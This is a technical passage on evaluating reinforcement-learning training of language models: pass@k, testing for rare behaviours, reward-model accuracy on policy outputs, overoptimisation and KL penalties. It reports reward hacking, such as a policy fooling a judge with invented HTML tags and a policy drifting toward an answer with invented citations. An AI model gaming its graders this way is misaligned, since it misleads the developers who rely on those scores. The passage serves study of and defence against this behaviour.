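Both sides rely on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt contributes $1-(1-p)^k$, which is one minus the missing-sample formula. A large $k$ reveals solutions that the model rarely produces.

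*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when allowed one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models did better when allowed many. The base models could also already have produced the reasoning in the trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns.

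Two invented problems show how the curves can cross.

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training has nearly tripled the single-attempt score, but the model now almost never produces the solution to the second problem. Someone who uses the model once per question will prefer the trained version, while someone who samples hundreds of answers and checks them all will prefer the base model.

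The average can fall even when training finds new solutions, because the model may lose more than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) measures gains and losses separately. After each pass through the training data, it retests the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable, both on maths problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. But as training went on, the model stopped solving a growing number of problems that had been solvable. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

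This is the most direct evidence against the claim that RLVR cannot go beyond the base model, but 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. If researchers gave the same model another 256 attempts at such problems, without any RLVR, 23 per cent of them would seem to have become solvable. To show that training made the difference, its gain has to be larger than the gain from a second set of base-model samples.

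Evidence from inside the model is suggestive at best. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracks features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity, and scores how strongly each is linked to reasoning. Thirteen features scored near zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly positive by the end. The researchers describe them as behaviours that RLVR builds from scratch. But a new internal pattern could make the model produce an old solution more reliably, so this doesn't show that the model's outputs are new.

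A third account removes much of the disagreement. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that a solution succeeds only if every step does, so the probability of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, it succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. Training has only improved skills the model already had, but the model now solves a problem that nobody would have seen it solve before.

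On this view, whether a solution is "new" depends on how many samples one is willing to draw. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so the claim that training never leaves the base model's distribution is true but not very informative. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of both sides, similarly concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may bring out new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

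*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting, alongside the final score, which problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves. It also proposes a method that protects problems the base model solves only occasionally, and finds that most of the method's advantage comes from not losing them. The method estimates which problems need protection from a limited number of samples, so it can miss some of those the base model solves least often.

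### Testing for gaps

The most basic test is to draw many samples from the starting policy. The developer chooses the lowest rate that matters and draws about three times its inverse, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 responses. Comparing these with the same number of responses from the released policy shows which behaviours training has added, removed or made rarer. A second set from the starting policy shows how much of the difference is chance. Both policies need the same prompts and sampling settings, because a setting that cuts off unlikely tokens can remove a rare response.

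Some behaviours are too rare for this, and the developer can look for them with forced prefixes. The developer writes the opening of the response, and the model continues from there. For D, the prefix might be "Before I answer, which other medicines do you take?" Then

$$P(\text{D}) \;\ge\; P(\text{prefix})\times P(\text{D}\mid\text{prefix})$$

The developer can calculate the first factor exactly by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in the prefix, and estimate the second from a modest number of continuations. If the prefix has probability 0.0002 and half of 100 continuations give the warning, D has a probability of around 0.0001. It could be higher, because the model may reach the same warning from other openings. A high success rate after the prefix means the model can give the answer but rarely starts it. A low rate is harder to interpret, since models often do worse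 when they continue text they would not have written, as Li and Goyal found.

Counting responses by category shows which kinds of behaviour the training reward tested. Before looking at the log, the developer writes down the categories that matter, such as "asks about other medicines" or "recommends a change of dose", then counts how many responses in each category appeared, at which checkpoints, and how many were in groups whose rewards differed. A category with two examples among 800 responses has hardly been tested, even if both received the right score.

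A list like this can't include behaviour that nobody thought of, but the responses give some indication of how much there is. Suppose the developer sorts all $n = 800$ responses into types without using a list. A type with probability $p$ appears exactly once with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, and it contributes $p(1-p)^n$ to the probability that the next response is of a new type. The first expression is about $n$ times the second, so the number of types seen exactly once, divided by $n$, estimates how often the policy does something that is not in the sample. If 12 types appeared only once, about 1.5 per cent of new responses will be of a type the developer hasn't seen. This estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the responses into types.

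When a category has a count of zero, the developer can still report an upper limit on its rate. The 95 per cent limit is the value of $p$ at which a zero count would have a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 800 responses the limit is 0.37 per cent, which is 37 times D's true rate. A developer who finds no examples in those 800 responses can rule out a rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000. If the developer checks 20 categories and wants 95 per cent confidence that all the limits hold together, each limit rises to about 0.75 per cent.

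The formula assumes independent samples, but repeated responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Suppose that 1 per cent of prompts always trigger a harmful answer. A test with 800 different prompts would almost certainly include at least one of them. A test with eight responses to each of 100 prompts also produces 800 responses, but it has a 37 per cent chance of missing them all. To put an upper bound on the average rate of harmful answers across users' prompts, the developer should draw a new prompt for every response.

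The limit also depends on recognising the behaviour when it appears. If an automated classifier catches only 80 per cent of cases, the developer has to divide the limit by 0.8, which raises it from 0.37 per cent to 0.47 per cent. Measuring that catch rate requires positive cases, which the sample lacks but the responses produced with forced prefixes can supply.

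## Testing a reward model on the outputs of the policy it trained

Developers usually test a reward model once, on labelled pairs of responses from before policy training. As training makes the policy's responses less like those in the test, the reward model can become much less accurate on the responses it has to score, even though its weights never change.

### How accuracy falls while the weights stay the same

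In the example about a drug's side effects, the reward model gives 0 to the short answer (A), 1 to the fuller answer (B) and 3 to the worst answer (C), which invents citations. It correctly ranks B above A but wrongly ranks C above both.

To measure accuracy on the policy's own outputs, a developer samples two responses, discards the pair if they are the same, and checks whether the better one has the higher score. Only pairs of A and B count as correct, so

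$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\pi(A)\pi(B)}{\pi(A)\pi(B)+\pi(A)\pi(C)+\pi(B)\pi(C)}$$

For the starting policy, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, this is $0.081/(0.081+0.009+0.0009)$, or about 0.89. The table shows the same calculation for the two rounds of KL-penalised training described earlier.

| Policy | A and B (ranked correctly) | A and C (ranked wrongly) | B and C (ranked wrongly) |
|---|---|---|---|
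| Start | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| After one round | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| After two rounds | 9% | 53% | 39% |

The reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs falls from 89 per cent to 49 per cent after the first round of training, and to 9 per cent after the second. Its accuracy on a held-out test set from the starting policy would still be 89 per cent after both rounds, because neither the reward model nor the test set has changed. On the final policy's outputs, a developer would choose the better response much more often by picking the one with the lower score.

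Policy training doesn't always lower the reward model's accuracy. If the reward model's only mistake were to rank two answers in the wrong order, and it scored both well below the rest, training would make both answers rarer and accuracy would rise. Accuracy falls in the example because the mistake is among the answers that the reward model scores highest.

### When the score rises and quality falls

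Suppose the true quality of the three answers is 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. The table shows the effect of weakening the KL penalty.

| KL penalty $\beta$ | KL from start (nats) | Average score | Average true quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 89% |
| 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.095 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 2.28 | −0.60 | 9% |

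The average score rises in every row. True quality rises slightly at first, while the policy is mainly learning to give B, and then falls as the policy shifts to C. Training past the peak in true quality is called overoptimisation. Accuracy has already dropped to 76 per cent when true quality peaks, so a moderate fall in accuracy doesn't prove that training has started to reduce quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this pattern with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It plotted the scores from the gold model and the proxy (the reward model used to train the policy) against the KL divergence from the starting policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov summarise the lesson, which is that proxy scores may rise while quality under a separate reference gets worse.

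In their own experiment, Raychev and colleagues found the same thing with newer models and a creative-writing task. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained on pairs of Reddit stories with readers' votes deciding which was better. On held-out pairs, its choices matched the votes 79 per cent of the time. They then trained smaller judges on the gold model's verdicts and used those judges to label pairs for online DPO. They had the judge and the gold model separately compare stories from different stages of each policy's training, and converted the verdicts into Elo ratings. A 400-point Elo lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

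In one run, the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the judge rose by 163 points, while its rating from the gold model fell by 301. These changes imply that the judge would pick the later policy's story about 72 per cent of the time, and that the gold model would pick the earlier policy's about 85 per cent of the time.

Moving further from the starting point isn't always harmful. When Raychev and colleagues reduced $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 with another judge, the smoothed KL divergence in their logs rose from about 0.06 to 0.89, and the best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The point at which quality starts to fall depends on the judge, the policy and the task, so a developer can't take a safe KL limit from someone else's experiment.

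### Benchmarks and best-of-n

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses, with labels for which responses are better. Many developers use the same benchmark, so its responses don't come from the policy that any one of them is about to train.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, also object that benchmark makers often produce bad responses by deliberately spoiling good ones, which creates errors unlike those a policy makes by itself. They instead collected 16,038 pairs of responses that people had voted on, along with 2,555 prompts that each had 32 responses from a single model and a check on whether each response was correct. They also trained language models with different reward models and asked the public to compare the results on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. Among the top reward models,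 those with higher scores on RewardBench, the main benchmark of the time, tended to produce worse language models.

For *RewardBench 2*, the successor to RewardBench, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. On most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

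Malik and colleagues then tested how well the benchmark predicts results in two uses of a reward model. The first is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from the same language model on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average task result was 0.87.

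The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of PPO training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies with similar averages, about the same as the 60.3 of a DPO model trained on the same preference data. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, so these figures would not show any later collapse.

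Results fell sharply when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO, and fell even more when it started from a different model than the policy did. Because of this second mismatch, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. The mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which comes from the same base model as Tulu 3, so sharing a base model does not guarantee a good match. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

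The drug example shows why best-of-n and training can give such different results. If the starting policy generates 16 answers and the reward model picks one, it picks B 67 per cent of the time, A 19 per cent and C 15 per cent. This raises average quality from 0.08 to 0.52, whereas training with $\beta = 1$ on the same reward model lowers it to 0.03.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and it can select C only if C is among the 16 answers. In training, the size of the scores matters too. C's lead of 2 points over B multiplies the odds of C relative to B by 7.4 in each round. A developer who has tested a reward model only with best-of-n therefore doesn't know how the model will behave in training.

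### Two judges with the same score

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found that two judges with nearly identical benchmark scores had opposite effects on training. The judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, are language models that write an explanation before giving a verdict, and their scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The researchers used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on a mix of general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tasks.

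Lai and colleagues think the difference lies in how often a judge reaches the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, someone is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly picks a kind reply over a cold one, but its stated reason is that the bullet points make the reply easier to read. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the explanation missed the real reason in 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's.

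If this account is right, it explains why the problem appears only once the policy changes. In the benchmark pairs, kindness and bullet points often occur together, so a judge that favors bullet points often picks the better response. But during training, the policy can learn to add bullet points without the kindness.

Across the judges in the study, ordinary accuracy correlated with the results of policy training at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which requires both the right verdict and a sound explanation, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Lai and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter judge in two ways. Rewarding only correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with bad explanations from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. Rewarding good explanations as well raised accuracy to 76.3 per cent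 and lowered that share to 29.2 per cent. The policy trained with the second judge averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the first.

The high correlations need confirmation from other researchers. They come from a small group of judges, several of which Lai and colleagues had trained. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the benchmarks' reference explanations and checked whether each judge's explanation matched them. A judge's written explanation may also differ from the process that produced its verdict.

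### Which errors matter

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes damage training, some make little difference and some speed it up. They analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Training raises the logit of response $y$ at a rate of

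$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is its score and $V$ is the policy's current average score.

A wrong score below the average score $V$ usually does little harm, because training lowers the response's logit whether the score is slightly or far below $V$. The exception is a very good response that the reward model scores below $V$.

A wrong score for a rare response also makes little difference at first, because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors barely affect the outcome if the response is rare enough, but longer training requires it to be much rarer. With features of length 1, it must be about 22,000 times rarer for each extra unit of training time. In the drug example, C rises from 1 per cent to 72 per cent after two rounds, so a developer can't dismiss a scoring mistake just because the starting policy rarely triggers it.

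Some reward model errors help because a mediocre response can hold training back. Suppose the policy gives the best response 0.1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 10 per cent of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true scores of 1, 0.8 and −1. The logit of the mediocre response then rises 89 times as fast as that of the best one. Because probabilities sum to one, the best response can become less likely even while its logit is rising. The policy can settle on the mediocre response and take a very long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response a score of −1, the policy would move directly towards the best response instead. Shang and colleagues observed both outcomes in simulations with these scores.

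They found a similar effect with rule-based rewards. Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two formatting rules at once, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. Giving half credit for following one rule could lead it to learn only the easier rule, while giving credit only when it followed both could teach it both. In other cases partial credit worked better, so which reward works better depends on what the policy can already do.

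A reward model's accuracy can predict training results poorly even when it is measured on preference pairs from the dataset that supplied the training prompts. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, and repeated every run three times. A separate reward model provided the true scores. The rank correlation between accuracy on those preference pairs and the improvement in true score stayed below 0.4, and was negative for some policies.

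They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a mistake if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. This usually predicted the results better, but still weakly. Giving more weight to responses that the starting policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. In the drug example, ignoring low-scoring mistakes would change nothing, because C's score of 3 is above the policy's average at every stage.

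### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of judge on the story-writing task: "thinking" judges, which were trained with GRPO and write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and "answer-only" judges, which were trained with supervised fine-tuning and give just the verdict. On held-out pairs of human stories, the thinking judges were more accurate at all five model sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

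The order usually reversed when the judges were used to train policies. The answer-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, these policies had an average advantage of 126 Elo points, so the gold model would pick their stories about two-thirds of the time.

Further training could make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A thinking judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 per cent accuracy. Larger policies also reached their peak rating earlier. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run. This may be because larger policies find the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment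 did not test that.

The evidence that answer-only judges train better policies is weak. Each of the eight settings had one run, and the confidence interval for the difference in peak rating excluded zero in only five. The gold model is also an answer-only judge from the same family, so it may favour policies trained with similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it picked the story from the policy trained with an answer-only judge 42 times (52.5 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 41.7 to 63.1).

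A policy could also get a high gold rating despite obvious faults. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line.

The experiment shows that a judge that is more accurate on a fixed test set can produce a policy that the gold model scores lower. Raychev and colleagues could not test whether accuracy on the policies' own stories would have identified the better judge, because the saved records did not let them reliably match verdicts to individual stories.

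### Whether the scores still work as probabilities

A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the drug example's reward model 73 per cent confidence that B beats A, 88 per cent that C beats B and 95 per cent that C beats A. If labellers always pick the truly better answer, the model's average confidence on the policy's pairs moves in the opposite direction from its accuracy.

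| Policy | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 89% |
| After one round | 84% | 49% |
| After two rounds | 91% | 9% |

A common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts predictions into bins by confidence and calculates

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. A low ECE doesn't make a judge useful. If 60 per cent of answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer a 60 per cent chance has an ECE of zero but can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

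Agnihotri and Kapoor (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 2026) provide good evidence that calibration can survive policy training. Their judge reads a maths problem and an answer, but not the correct solution, and gives a probability that the final answer is right. They calibrated it by fitting two parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models. They then froze the judge and used its probabilities as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B.

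The run lasted 100 steps and produced 25,600 answers, all of which the researchers checked against an answer key. The judge's ECE on these answers was 0.074. A second judge, which used the same 27-billion-parameter base model but took its probabilities from ordinary next-word predictions, had an ECE of 0.141 in its own run. The first judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy showed no sign of learning to earn undeserved rewards. On a standard maths test, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent after training with the answer key itself.

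The judge's errors did not grow over the run, even though its calibration included none of this policy's answers. This counts against the view that a frozen reward model must become less accurate once a policy trains against it.

However, the result comes from a favourable case, because maths answers are either right or wrong. A policy that writes advice or stories can often raise its score through length, tone or formatting. Each reward was tested in only one short run of 100 steps, and the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. Accuracy rose by less than five points and answers became about a quarter longer, so the policy may not have changed enough to expose the judge's weaknesses. Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the judge.

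Calibration was worse in a second run, which used only problems that the starting policy usually failed. The judge gave answers an average probability of 28 per cent of being correct, while 17 per cent were correct, and ECE rose to 0.11. The developer caused this shift by choosing harder prompts.

On the hard problems, the judge still gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 89 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent in the main run. A reward model can therefore keep most of its ability to rank answers while its probabilities become unreliable.

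Calibration also varied by subject. On a separate set of coding answers, the judge was right only 74 per cent of the time when it gave a probability above 90 per cent. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled coding answers reduced ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. A developer who trains on several kinds of task should check calibration on each kind.

### The checkpoint test

A developer can test a reward model at several points during the training run to find out whether it still works on the outputs of the policy it trained.

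1. Save the starting policy, the released policy and several checkpoints between them. Estimate each one's KL divergence from the original starting policy, and group checkpoints with similar values into bands.
2. Set aside prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy trained on. At each checkpoint, draw two responses to each prompt with the sampling settings used in training. Discard pairs in which the two responses are equivalent, and record how many there were.
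3. Ask people to choose the better response without seeing the scores or the checkpoint, and show the two responses in random order. An automatic check can replace people where a reliable one exists. Have a second person label some of the pairs in every band.
4. Report the reward model's accuracy and average confidence in each band, with margins of error.
5. For a separate set of prompts, draw 100 responses each. Ask people to compare the highest-scored response with one chosen at random.
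6. Ask people to compare responses from each later checkpoint with responses from the starting policy.

KL bands order the checkpoints of one run but don't measure harm. In the drug example, a policy that always gave B would be perfect despite being 2.41 nats from the starting policy, while the policy after one round is only 0.33 nats away and invents citations 15 per cent of the time.

The second set of labels helps to explain any fall in the reward model's accuracy. As a policy improves, its two responses to a prompt may become so similar that people disagree about which is better, and accuracy would then fall without any new fault in the reward model. If two people agreed on 85 per cent of pairs at the start and 65 per cent later, harder pairs would account for at least some of the fall.

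The highest-scored responses need their own test because training makes them more common. Testing them can also reveal a problem before training starts. In the drug example, a random response from the starting policy has a 1 per cent chance of being C. Among 100 responses, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is C, and the reward model would then score it highest. If 50 prompts behaved this way, the highest-scored response would contain invented citations for about 32 of them. This test would take 5,000 responses but only 50 comparisons from labellers.

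The comparison with the starting policy shows whether training has improved the model overall. Accuracy within a band can't show this, because it depends only on how the reward model ranks responses from the same checkpoint.

### How many labels the test needs

For an accuracy of $p$ and a margin of error of $m$ at 95 per cent confidence, the number of labelled pairs is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

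| Margin of error | Labels per band if accuracy is near 50% | Labels per band if accuracy is near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

A developer doesn't know the accuracy in advance, so 385 labels per band is a sensible minimum for a margin of 5 points. Five bands would need 1,925 labels in total. That is still too few to reliably detect a 5-point fall in accuracy between two bands, because the margin on the difference is about 7 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes 769 labels per band.

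These figures assume one pair per prompt, because pairs from the same prompt are not independent. They also assume the labels are always right. If labellers choose the better response 80 per cent of the time, measured accuracies move towards 50 per cent. In the drug example, true accuracies of 89 and 9 per cent would appear as about 73 and 25 per cent. A developer who knows the labellers' error rate can correct for this, but needs 2.8 times as many labels for the same margin of error.

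Estimating ECE also takes more labels than estimating accuracy. With 385 labels spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated reward model would still show an ECE of about 0.05 by chance. With so few labels, the difference between average confidence and accuracy is more reliable, although overconfidence on some comparisons can cancel out underconfidence on others.

If the developer later uses these labels to retrain the reward model, the next test will need new ones.

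## Keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changes

When a reward model becomes less accurate on the outputs of the policy it trains, a developer has three main remedies.

| Remedy | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the policy near its starting point with a KL penalty | The policy has less room to improve | The reward model is accurate near the starting policy |
| Retrain the reward model on the old labels, with new weights | Computing time | The old pairs include enough of what the policy now writes |
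| Collect labels on new responses and retrain | Labelling and computing time in every round | Labellers can see the reward model's mistakes |

### What a KL penalty buys

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the responses the reward model was trained on, without changing the reward model itself. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, work out how much harm the reward model's errors can do once the policy has moved.

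Let $e(x,y)$ be the reward model's score minus the true reward. Write $D_{\text{train}}$ for the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, $D_\theta$ for the distribution that the current policy produces, and $w = D_\theta/D_{\text{train}}$ for the ratio between them. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w\,e]\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w^2]}}_{C(\theta)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}$$

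This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The first factor is a coverage coefficient based on the average squared ratio instead of the largest ratio, and it equals 1 when the policy has not changed. The second factor is the reward model's typical error on its own training distribution.

In the example about a drug's side effects, the reward model's only mistake is to score response C, the answer with invented citations, 4 points too high. Since C makes up 1 per cent of the starting policy's responses, the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.01\times 16} = 0.4$.

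| Policy | KL from start (nats) | $C(\theta)$ | Bound on the gap between average score and true quality | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| After one round | 0.33 | 1.76 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| After two rounds | 2.84 | 7.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |

The bound is nearly exact by the second round, because the policy has moved towards the one response that the reward model gets wrong.

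A KL penalty controls this coefficient only loosely. $C(\theta)$ is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, but it can be large even when the divergence is small. Suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales down all other probabilities proportionally. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, yet the coefficient is 10, higher than in any row of the table. The average KL divergence can therefore stay small while the policy learns to exploit a reward model error on a response that was originally very rare.

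The penalty also does not correct for a change in prompts. Tang, Chen and He show that the coefficient is at most the product of one factor for the prompts and another for the policy. If 10 per cent of the labelled prompts are medical and the developer trains the policy on prompts that are 50 per cent medical, the prompt factor is 1.67 before the policy changes. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues got much worse results when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts.

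Many implementations weaken the penalty further. They estimate the KL divergence from the log-ratio $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of each sampled response, and clip extreme values to keep training stable. If the cap in the drug example is 2 and $\beta = 1$, a policy that always gives C gets a reward of 3 and a penalty of 2 instead of 4.6. Its total of 1.0 is higher than the round-one policy's 0.40 under the same clipped objective, so the penalty no longer prevents the collapse onto C. Tang, Chen and He derive a cap that balances sampling noise against this kind of distortion for a fixed policy. With 1,000 prompts, one response to each and 95 per cent confidence, it clips about 19 per cent of the log-ratios. After one round in the example, those would include the log-ratios of every response of type C.

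Developers cannot calculate the bound for a real model because it depends on the true reward, so it is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong.

### When the penalty helps in practice

How much the penalty helps depends on how easily the policy can exploit the grader. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with three kinds of grader. The chat figures below are win rates against reference answers, and the maths figures are accuracy on GSM8K. The language-model judge in the maths runs had 1.5 billion parameters and could see the correct answer.

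| Grader and size of policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, chat, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge, maths, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, maths, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based check, maths, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check, maths, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

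When a language model judged the answers and there was no penalty, the larger maths policy ended up far worse than it started. In a similar run, the smaller policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. With a rule-based check instead, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. Several developers have recently stopped using the penalty with rule-based rewards, which fits these results.

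Gradient regularisation, shown in the last column, is an alternative to the KL penalty. It penalises the size of the policy gradient, which steers training towards policies whose reward hardly changes when the parameters change slightly. The reasoning is that if two nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. The policy can move far from its starting point as long as it avoids sharp peaks in the reward.

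The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, which text generation does not have, and the method can't detect a reward model that is wrong over a broad region. For example, if every answer with invented citations gets a high score, the reward has no sharp peak among those answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even make reward hacking worse in such a case, though they did not see this happen.

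### Reweighting the old labels

A developer who wants the policy to change further but can't afford new labels can try to use the old ones to approximate them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this with importance sampling, the same technique used to correct policy updates for stale data.

If the pairs came from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the probability of drawing a given prompt, pair of responses and label is

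$$P(x)\;\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_0(y_l\mid x)\;P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

For pairs from the current policy $\pi$, only the two middle factors change. The prompts are the same, and a labeller's preference between two given texts does not depend on which model wrote them. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives the weight for each pair:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

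The developer multiplies each pair's loss by this weight and retrains the reward model. On average, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama argue that standard RLHF is inconsistent without such a correction. In statistics, an estimate is inconsistent if it fails to reach the right value even with unlimited data. Their argument has three steps:

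1. Training on pairs from $\pi_0$ finds the reward model that fits best on $\pi_0$'s responses.
2. After the first update, the policy needs the reward model that fits best on its own responses.
3. If no available reward model matches the true preferences everywhere, these two can differ, and more labels from $\pi_0$ won't close the gap.

The condition in the last step matters. Suppose the reward model in the drug example can measure only length, giving A, B and C scores of 0, $s$ and $2s$, and training can adjust only $s$. With unlimited correct labels on pairs from the starting policy, $s$ settles at 0.50, because most of the informative pairs compare A with B, and B, the longer answer, is better. With unlimited correct labels on pairs from the round-one policy, $s$ settles at −0.21, because many of those pairs contain C, the longest and worst answer. Reweighting the old pairs would also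 give −0.21. No value of $s$ gives the right order, which is B, A, C, so the new reward model correctly puts C last but wrongly puts A above B.

A reward model that could give each answer its own score would learn the true scores of 0, 1 and −1 from unlimited labels on pairs from either policy, so reweighting would only add noise. Large reward models are closer to this case than small ones, but nobody can check whether a real reward model can represent human preferences exactly.

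### How quickly the old labels run out

The noise can be severe. In the drug example, a thousand pairs from the starting policy include about two that compare B with C. After one round of training, each of the two has a weight of 30, so together they stand in for the 54 such pairs the new policy would produce. A labeller's mistake on one of them would count 30 times in the reweighted data.

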